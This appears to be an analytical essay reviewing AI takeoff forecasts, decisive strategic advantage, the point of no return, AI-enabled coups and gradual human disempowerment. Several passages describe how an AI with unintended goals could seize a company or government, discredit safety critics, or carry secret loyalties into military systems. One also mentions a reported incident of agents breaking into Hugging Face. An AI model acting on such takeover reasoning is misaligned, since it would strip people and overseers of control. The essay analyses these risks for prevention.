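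Judgment may determine whether the software loop can sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. For progress to sustain itself in the model, research effort has to rise by about 17 per cent for each point that AI gains on a general capability index. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated a rise of only about 9 per cent. With the *TasteVal* trend added, progress sustains itself under most of their assumptions if AI directs every experiment and the lab spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

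### From acceleration to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, took METR's estimate as a reason to bring its forecasts forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group used several methods to date it:

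| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

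The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasts, and several methods rely on data or self-reports from the same company. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, most of these dates will be too early. The simulations give a later date when they must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

Jaffe and Sherburn had already put their own trend into the group's August model. This change moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, assuming that the parts of research taste they hadn't measured improve equally fast. Owen and Bye wrote in the same month that AI was "far from automating AI R&D". Accepting both that judgment and the 2027 forecast means expecting models to learn to invent within about a year.

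Even the group's own comparisons depend on which quantity is measured. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent, and by November they judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

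### Has takeoff begun?

| Measure | Takeoff begins when | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock | A machine reaches human level | Depends on the definition of AGI |
| Davidson's growth measure | World growth reaches 5% a year because of new technology | No sign of it |
| Davidson's capability measure | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Possible, but unmeasured |
| AI Futures Project | AI fully automates coding | Still a forecast in August |
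| Software feedback loop | AI noticeably speeds up AI research | Probably yes, at Anthropic |

The table omits Christiano's criterion and Kokotajlo's conditions because they classify a takeoff but don't specify when it starts. Some of Kokotajlo's conditions seem to hold. For example, there has been at least one plausible warning shot, the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such events may or may not lead to action.

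The capability row is uncertain because Davidson's measure concerns single tasks, and tests of whole jobs can't settle it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, but AI that falls short of that standard might still be able to do a fifth of the tasks.

Economic and strategic measures of takeoff can differ widely in timing, as Christiano's recent views show. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano said in November 2026 that AI could take over within six to twelve months. A takeover that soon would almost certainly come before his own sign of a slow takeoff, a complete four-year doubling of world output. After three years of growth at about 3 per cent, output would have to rise by more than 80 per cent in the fourth year to complete the doubling.

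Bostrom's crossover, the point beyond which AI supplies most of the effort to improve itself, may be a better marker of danger than any row in the table. Whether Anthropic has reached it depends on what one counts. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI is responsible for a little under 40 per cent of current progress. On Cotra's estimate, a researcher with AI does ten days' work in one, which would make AI's share of the labour far more than half. But a tenfold gain for people who use AI doesn't mean that AI could do nine tenths of the work without them. In Epoch's test, where the models worked without human help, the better one achieved 15 per cent of what a single human paper had.

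## Decisive strategic advantage without a sudden jump

When research speeds up, a six-month lead represents more progress than it used to. A project slightly ahead of its rivals might therefore gain a large advantage during a takeoff, even if no AI jumps above the earlier trend. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that this advantage could be large enough for the project to dominate the world. He later found a serious mistake in the argument, but some of it still holds after the correction.

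### Having the advantage and using it

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), in Bostrom's sense, is able to dominate the world but might not do so. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) points out that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. Two rivals could even have a DSA at the same time, if whichever attacked first would win.

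Kokotajlo worried that an AI with goals of its own might conquer the world from inside the leading project. He did not expect a group of people to do so. People who kept control of their AI might use the same lead for something more modest, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

Bostrom thinks that much of what restrains people would not restrain AI. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives the example of a bet. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome would accept if the odds were slightly better than even.

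### A thirty-year lead in three years

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument a picture he had heard from Christiano, in which the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. This is what he meant by a "soft takeoff". Many people thought it ruled out a DSA, because progress would be continuous and many projects would share in it. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could still gain a DSA at 30 per cent or more. He relied on four premises:

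1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about 30 years would have let a great power dominate the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is enough.
3. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length.
4. A leading AI project could keep such a lead for several years.

Kokotajlo supported the 30-year figure with the Elo system, which rates the strength of chess players. A player who is D points stronger than an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 400-point advantage gives an expected score of about 91 per cent. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been in 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

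A reader objected that Germany's army would have collapsed in 1910 without its trade and supply networks. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first, or adapted its economy within a year or two. The reader answered that the tanks would have run out of fuel before finishing the conquest, because 1910 industry couldn't supply them, and Kokotajlo accepted that this might be right. An army's strength depends on the economy around it. American forces in Afghanistan also had far better technology than their opponents, and still suffered a political defeat.

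Kokotajlo argued that leads can last, pointing out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but needed four more years to build its own bomb. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little during a soft takeoff, since they depend on people and institutions that would change much more slowly than the technology. A project also would not have to sell its secrets to survive. DeepMind had never made a profit by 2019, but its parent company kept funding it.

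He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive, with one of them a year ahead. He thought that even if its lead narrowed to six months, it would equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach the 30-year mark only in the faster part of his range.

In response to the common objection that no project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined, Kokotajlo argued that it wouldn't have to. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 ideas a year, the leading project produces another 12 that it keeps secret, and the second-best project keeps 10 of its own secret. Both projects can use the published ideas, so the leader's advantage over the second-best project grows by two ideas a year, even though the leader produces only a tiny fraction of the total.

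### Ideas and clock time

The mistake was to measure leads in two different units. A lead in ideas is the number of ideas a project has that its rivals lack. A lead in clock time is how long the rivals will need to reach the project's current position. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, the same lead in ideas gives a tenth of the lead in clock time.

Suppose the world finds P ideas a year today, and dominance requires a 30-year lead at that pace, or 30P ideas. If the world found 10P ideas a year, a 3-year lead would be enough, but it would still amount to 30P ideas. A project that is 3 years ahead today leads by only 3P ideas.

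| Pace of research | Lead needed | Ideas in that lead | Ideas in a lead of that length today | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P a year | 30 years | 30P | 30P | None |
| 10P a year | 3 years | 30P | 3P | Tenfold |
| 100P a year | 0.3 years | 30P | 0.3P | A hundredfold |

Three-year leads may be common now, but to keep one during the takeoff, a project would have to increase its private stock tenfold. If the stock stayed at 3P, the lead would shrink to less than four months. Kokotajlo concludes in a review that a project responsible for only a small part of the world's progress would find it almost as hard to keep a 3-year lead during the takeoff as to turn a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

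He compares two projects that share nothing with each other to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead, while the distance between them grows. But suppose the leading project produces only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research. Public research then acts like a wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 per cent of the leader's acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

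The correction therefore matters less for a project that does most of the research itself, or whose secrets last. In an invented five-year takeoff, the world finds 2P, 4P, 6P, 8P and then 10P ideas a year, or 30P in all. The leader starts with 3P private ideas, finds a fixed share of the new ones, and tries to keep all of those secret. Its rivals publish everything. The table shows the leader's private stock after five years if ideas never leak, if each leaks after two years, and if each leaks after 0.2 years.

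| Leader's share of new ideas | No leaks | Leaks after 2 years | Leaks after 0.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6P | 1.8P | 0.2P |
| 30% | 12P | 5.4P | 0.6P |
| 90% | 30P | 16.2P | 1.8P |

Only a leader that does 90 per cent of the research and leaks nothing reaches 30P. Kokotajlo nevertheless thought that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a DSA. He could be right if the company's share grew during the takeoff, because private ideas also speed up the project that has them. The table omits this effect because it holds shares fixed.

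How long secrets take to leak also makes a large difference. If they take two years both before the takeoff and at its end, the leader keeps nine times as much as it would if leaks had sped up tenfold along with research.

### How fast rivals can copy

Kokotajlo returned to the subject of leaks in an online discussion with Davidson about Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He argued that engineers reverse-engineer a foreign product at human speed, however quickly it was invented. If its makers are progressing at 100 times the normal pace, the product will be obsolete before anyone has copied it. He added that spying would become harder once AI had replaced the employees who might leak secrets.

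Davidson saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues. He also doubted that spies mattered as much as ordinary sales and publications. His essay gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The announcement alone, which included a graph showing that the model performed better when it did more computation, made similar systems much easier to build.

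Kokotajlo and Davidson were picturing different rivals. Kokotajlo had in mind a country with superhuman AI facing countries without it, while Davidson assumed that the countries catching up would also have good AI. Both accepted that the speed of copying depends on how good the follower's AI is. Kokotajlo estimated that in the very fast takeoff of *AI 2027*, AI six months behind the leader's speeds up research only about a hundredth as much. Davidson agreed that copying might be too slow in that case.

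Under more gradual progress, a follower six months behind would have AI almost as good as the leader's and could copy nearly as fast as the leader invents. Kokotajlo's point about leaks is therefore strongest when takeoff is very fast, which is also when a DSA was already most plausible.

### States and companies

Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and "eventually be able to win a war handily", but Christiano did not think a company could do the same. If progress depends mainly on computing power, a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he would call such a project a coalition of states.

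A project's starting size matters because the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which start with a good part of the world's resources. A project that spends $1 billion a year would have to double its share of the world economy about 16 times to reach half, and one that spends $100 billion would need nine doublings. Kokotajlo thought technology could make up for a lot of this difference in size. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably conquer the world of 1920, though he was less sure about the world of 1970.

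A government can also pay for secrecy more easily than a company can. A company that refuses to sell its best technology has less money for chips than competitors that sell theirs. A government can tax the whole economy, including those competitors, and spend the money on a secret project.

Forethought describes how a state could gain a DSA without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so a larger economy may grow faster. Suppose one trading bloc initially has 60 per cent of world output and grows by 6 per cent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 per cent and grows by 4 per cent. If each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, the larger bloc's share reaches 69 per cent after ten years and 86 per cent after fifteen.

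The bloc needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise everyone else could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. The United States might also pass half on its own if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

Copying is again the main obstacle. American AI companies would earn far more by working with foreign factories than by ignoring them, and many of the new robots would then come from countries such as Germany. To stop the technology spreading, the government would have to block profitable sales and make its own country poorer for a while. Davidson thinks a leading state could probably outgrow the world if it tried hard, but he doesn't know whether it would.

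Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden jump. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery that doubled every month, it would pass that total in nine months. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would turn the $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion over the same period. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances because its AI might by then have improved well beyond AGI.

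### Capturing a state from inside

Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that a company could use AI to gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", without having to defeat it in a war. He usually imagined that AI would already have taken over the company.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a few people could use AI to seize control of a state. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person. A company executive could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, which might pass them on to later systems, including military ones. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking.

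Only exclusive access requires a technological lead. A president whose robot soldiers obey every order could stage a coup even if five other countries had equally good robots. Under gradual progress, a coup is therefore a more serious possibility than a company conquering the world directly. Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher if a single project leads, but still serious if several projects have similar capabilities.

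Capturing a state leads to a DSA only if the state already has one or can get one. Forethought fears that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. They might also obtain a DSA more easily than an elected government, because they could stop companies from selling technology abroad.

These coups depend on AI far more capable than today's, and military takeovers mostly depend on armies using it widely. But an army doesn't have to automate completely, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to seize power.

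### A broad lead or a single strength

With jagged AI, a project could be far ahead in one field and level with its rivals in others. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" DSA, from superiority in many capabilities, from a "tall" one, from an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. Work on different capabilities draws on the same researchers and money, so projects may excel at different things.

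A large lead in one field matters only if its holder can turn it into power outside that field. An AI that excelled at nuclear strategy would be almost useless to a software company, but it might give a country with a large arsenal a temporary advantage over its rivals.

Computer security provided a real example on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index and found the model about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13). Most of the tests measured how well AI could exploit known software flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

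The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Twenty-one organisations disclosed far more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

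Mythos's seven-month lead over the trend falls within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but Anthropic could not plausibly have taken over the world in April 2026. Its lead over its closest rival was shorter, at roughly four months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out about two weeks later, was itself about three months ahead of trend. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index.

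Anthropic also used its lead for defence. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a few major technology companies access to Mythos so that they could secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as a differential access program. Anthropic could no longer have exploited the flaws these companies fixed, so sharing Mythos also made its lead less useful for attack.

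In 2026, even a hostile owner would have found it hard to use skill at hacking to take control of a country, since people still did most of the work of governments and armies. Forethought thinks hackers could stage a coup once militaries widely use fully autonomous weapons. A lead of the same size could then be much more dangerous than in 2026.

### How quickly the lead spreads

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts before everyone has access to the capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best of them 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in computer security in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that the gap in overall ability averaged four months from January to May. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured lags of 93 days for the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for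 Amazon's Ergo.

These gaps probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because the companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. The gaps are also measured in months, and a month covers more progress when research speeds up. If research is now 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month gap covers as much progress as a gap of more than eleven months did before. Open models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability.

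The rapid spread of AI capabilities makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it doesn't make everyone safer. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a forum post on the model, argues that rivals and open models will soon have similar skills, and that smaller groups will then be able to disrupt important computer systems. A group that did so at the right moment could help bring down a government, even if it were nowhere near a DSA.

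## The point of no return: one date or a gradual loss of influence

People could lose their chance to prevent an AI takeover years before any AI or company can dominate the world. In his 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo defined the point of no return (PONR) as the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI ...", and proposed it as a deadline for career plans.

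The day an AI takes political control would be a misleading deadline, because people could lose the ability to prevent it earlier. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developers' computers, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend). Rivals will soon release similar systems, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might take years, but nobody can prevent it any more. In another example, weak AI systems earn so much money that any proposal to slow AI development meets overwhelming political opposition, while safety research falls further behind. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about climate change. Its effects are delayed, so Ord would focus on "the time when you can do something about it".

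### Why it could come before faster growth

Kokotajlo thinks it is far from certain that AI will speed up growth in gross world product before the point of no return (PONR), though many people would expect that order. The two may depend on different abilities and involve different delays, and he gives reasons on both counts to expect the PONR first. The skills needed to win at politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Employers won't automate ordinary jobs until AI costs less than workers, but a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Economic change is also slowed because a new product needs testing and factories, and has to compete with companies that already paid for theirs. Conquest can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered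 Mexico in two years.

One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so economic growth should speed up first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 per cent, and that such AI might well be able to cause a point of no return too. The 30 per cent is a guess, but his reply doesn't depend on the exact figure. AI can be useful to millions of people without visibly changing world output. He concedes that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than gross world product. This makes sense because investors can respond to new abilities long before factories put them to use.

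### Politics, opposition and public reasoning

Kokotajlo lists nine ways in which the point of no return could come before growth, including one for possibilities he hasn't thought of. The most direct is political capture, in which an AI gains control of a government or becomes the power behind one faction.

An AI could also succeed with much less, by neutralising the people who would stop it. Suppose a faulty safety method has left it with goals its developers didn't intend. Some respected experts will already be saying that the method worked, and the AI only has to support them against critics who want more safeguards. When Kokotajlo wrote this, he called the critics a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. That is out of date, since Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. A larger opposition is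 harder to discredit, although AI companies now also have more money at stake.

The point of no return could even come without any AI having goals of its own. Political factions might use AI persuasion tools until public debate became so tribal that no government or AI project would take the risk from AI seriously. This could happen while AI was still unimpressive at everything except persuasion.

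All of these stories are plausible, and Kokotajlo is right that having several makes it more likely that at least one comes true. But a list of possibilities doesn't show that an early PONR is likely. Someone could write an equally long list of ways AI might speed up growth first, such as the short development cycles that Christiano expects.

### Europe in 1700

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. In 1700, world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth picked up around 1850. Yet by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and coerced many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the world had by then passed a point of no return. By 1700, unlike in 1000, it was fairly clear which culture would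 come to dominate, and that outcome was very hard to change.

If AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent of the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

The example of European conquest shows that conquest and growth can depend on different technologies, since ocean-going ships came centuries before steam-powered factories. It is much weaker evidence for a particular date, since the Aztecs lost their empire in 1521 but Britain only began its conquest of Bengal in 1757. In 1700 the Mughal Empire ruled most of India and Qing China was still expanding, so the outcome looks more settled in hindsight than it would have at the time. Many colonies later won independence, so the loss of political control wasn't always permanent.

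Kokotajlo concedes that the analogy is far from perfect and that other episodes might fit better. He isn't sure what in colonial history would correspond to a failure of AI alignment, but suggests the American Revolution as one candidate. He also considers a version in which computers and the internet are the ships and AI is the steam engine. In that version, the conquest is already under way and the big technology companies are the empires. The example supports only the conclusion he draws, that an early PONR wouldn't be totally inconsistent with history.

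### A cliff and a slope

A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post objected to treating the PONR as an event with a date. Suppose somebody wants to catch a falling one-kilogram ball in a net. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that breaks at 19.6 units has to catch it within two seconds, and a net twice as strong has four. We can't say when the ball passes its point of no return without saying which net is available.

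The reviewer expected influence over AI to be at least as complicated, with no single moment when it all went wrong. A pessimist, the reviewer argued, should think that people have already lost much of their chance, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against whatever influence people have now. His post mentions that influence might fade over several years, or might already have begun to fade, but the reviewer thought this gradual loss was the underlying reality and any date was an approximation to it.

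How good the approximation is depends on the shape of the decline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. Suppose the influence of people trying to reduce AI risk starts at 1 on such a scale. On an invented "cliff", it stays there for five years and then falls steadily to 0 within six months. On a "slope", it falls by 0.05 a year and reaches 0 after twenty years. The PONR depends on how much influence people must lose before it counts:

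| Share of influence lost | PONR on the cliff | PONR on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years 3 months | 10 years |
| 80% | 5 years 5 months | 16 years |
| 95% | 5 years 6 months | 19 years |

The choice of cut-off moves the date by less than three months on the cliff, so the date is informative there. On the slope it moves the date by nine years, and Kokotajlo's definition doesn't specify a cut-off.

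Treating the PONR as a single date can also lead to bad decisions when influence declines gradually. Suppose a research project would pay off in two years, while training a generation of officials would take twelve years but do three times as much good at today's level of influence. If the research would be worth 1 at today's level, and influence falls to 0.9 of that level after two years and 0.4 after twelve, the research is worth 0.9 and the training is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Someone who set the PONR at ten years and ruled out every plan that paid off later would reject the better option. If influence instead fell to zero at ten years, they would be right to reject the training, because it would be worth nothing.

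In practice nobody knows when a cliff will come, which makes the two cases more alike. If influence will collapse suddenly, and the collapse is equally likely at any moment in the next twenty years, there is a 40 per cent chance that influence is still intact after twelve. Expected influence then falls by 0.05 a year, as on the slope, so the training is again the better choice on average. But a cliff would come without warning, while people on the slope could notice after five years that they had lost a quarter of their influence.

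Kokotajlo measures losses from the present, so if influence shrinks by a constant proportion, the PONR never gets any closer. If influence halves every ten years, for example, losing 80 per cent of it takes about 23 years, so someone in 2026 would put the PONR in 2049. Someone who asked again in 2036, measuring from what was left, would put it in 2059. Fixing a starting year avoids this, but that year is another arbitrary choice.

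Influence could also rise before it falls. People today have to act without knowing which measures will work. If they learn enough over the next few years, they might achieve more than they can now, even with less access to governments and AI companies.

### Whose influence, which risk, which remedy

Different people also lose influence at different times. A company's safety researchers may be able to change a new model until the day of its release. An outside academic might lose influence much earlier, when the company stops sharing its methods. A government could still shut down the data centre after the release.

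The timing of the point of no return (PONR) also depends on the risk. Better methods for making AI obey its owner would reduce the danger of an AI rebellion but would not stop an owner from using obedient AI in a coup. The PONR for a coup could pass while people working to prevent a rebellion still had years to act.

Some remedies have their own deadlines. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI, and argues that legislators must pass it before AI replaces workers as the main source of government revenue, because governments would then have little incentive to help citizens. It compares such governments to states that live mainly on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for extensive public services. These two countries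 better illustrate a different danger, that a government which doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes can give them money while allowing them very little say in how they are governed.

One remedy can also postpone the deadline for another. Axios reports that in July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. If alignment research needs ten more years and superintelligence is on course to arrive in four, the PONR for that research has already passed unless somebody can delay superintelligence long enough.

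### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a gradual loss of human influence that does not end in a takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both reasons.

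Companies depend on human workers and managers. Once AI does the work better or more cheaply, a company that keeps people loses to one that replaces them. As people lose their wages, they lose influence as customers, and AI makes more and more of the decisions about what to produce.

A government needs citizens to pay taxes and to staff its offices and army. If AI provides the revenue and does the administration, officials have less reason to listen to voters. An AI-run security service could also put down a revolt.

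**Culture.** Until now, people have produced nearly all stories, arguments and ideas, and have decided which to pass on. AI can produce far more of them and tailor them to hold attention, and perhaps to exploit human weaknesses. Which ones spread may then depend less and less on whether they are good for people.

The losses reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and favourable publicity, and culture shapes what voters ask for. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep assigning the problem to somebody else's field. When he says that people will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth, and when he says that the state may stop looking after people, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the economy, the state and culture would all be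 growing less dependent on people at the same time.

Obedient AI doesn't solve this problem, since every system might faithfully do what its company or ministry asked. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours: the resources that support one group of people could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior. Spending those resources on "legacy" humans might come to look irresponsible. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. This is one person's estimate, and it covers far more than this scenario.

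Gradual disempowerment has no obvious deadline for preparations, and researchers interviewed for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* say that the time to prepare is now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests a stricter test than low influence. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining influence. By this test, citizens who could still overthrow a dictatorship have not passed the point of no return. The test is a better guide to what matters, but the chance of regaining influence may also fade slowly, in which case that chance needs a cut-off too.

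### Would people let it happen?

The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that any individual is already powerless against a united society, but is mostly safe because societies rarely unite against one person. He sees no reason to think that AI systems would collude against humans, particularly Chinese systems with American ones, and expects cheap, widely owned AI to preserve checks and balances.

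Cowen's point about collusion largely misses how people would lose influence. Companies can replace their workers one by one without coordinating, and rivalry between China and the United States would push both to automate faster. His point about ownership is stronger, because if people own the AI, its profits belong to them and they can spend the money on whatever they like.

A reader of the paper developed this objection in an online discussion. If AI is honest enough for its owners to know what it is doing, and the law doesn't let AI own property, power should end up with shareholders or politicians rather than AI. A co-author replied that competition would lead people to leave decisions to AI regardless of the law. Shareholders already know little about the companies they own, and a chief executive who sees that competition is forcing every company to do harm can't stop it alone. This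 reply explains well how most people could lose influence, but not how every wealthy owner would. Extreme concentration of power therefore seems better supported than a loss of influence by all humans, though the two outcomes would look much the same to somebody who owned nothing.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out resistance, because all its feedback loops make things worse and people passively lose power. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. During a 2023 strike, for example, American screenwriters contested the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist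 Party's control of the economy could each slow or redirect it.

The omission is serious, but resistance may work only for a limited time. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and it loses its force once AI can do their jobs. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strong labour laws in Europe would help less if European companies lost their markets to fully automated rivals abroad. His criticism therefore makes a smooth, worldwide decline in human influence seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

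*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, human influence starts its decline from a lower level, and governance proposals that rely on those corrections may not work. The post also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate work to AI because it is more efficient than they are, lose the skills to do the work themselves, and so find it increasingly hard to resist.

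Other work from 2026 examines the early stages of a gradual loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people value, people could lose influence even while many still have jobs, and employment figures would not show the loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline begins with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It treats the political effects of social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening, which is too confident because those effects are hard to separate from other causes of political division.

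A slow decline can still end suddenly. Jedlička's "social singularity" is an abrupt upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if AI doesn't escape control quickly first, and adds that it makes coups more likely. If citizens lost half their influence over ten years and a coup took the rest in a week, the coup would have a clear date, but the best time to prevent it would have been during those ten years.

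## Arguments that expected one decisive arrival

Someone who expects AGI, takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) to come within a year of one another has good reason to plan around a single date. That expectation underlies the arguments for racing to AGI and for using the first AGI to stop everyone else's, as well as the warning that people will get only one try at aligning a dangerous AI. In the numbered arguments, a dagger (†) marks each premise that holds only if the three thresholds arrive together.

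### The race to be first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published in June 2024. Going by *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. One country will reach AGI before its rivals.†
2. AGI will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later.†
3. Superintelligence will give its owner a DSA, because it will accelerate every field of science and technology.†
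4. The advantage will last.
5. If China holds it, the result may be a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.
6. So the United States must get there first.

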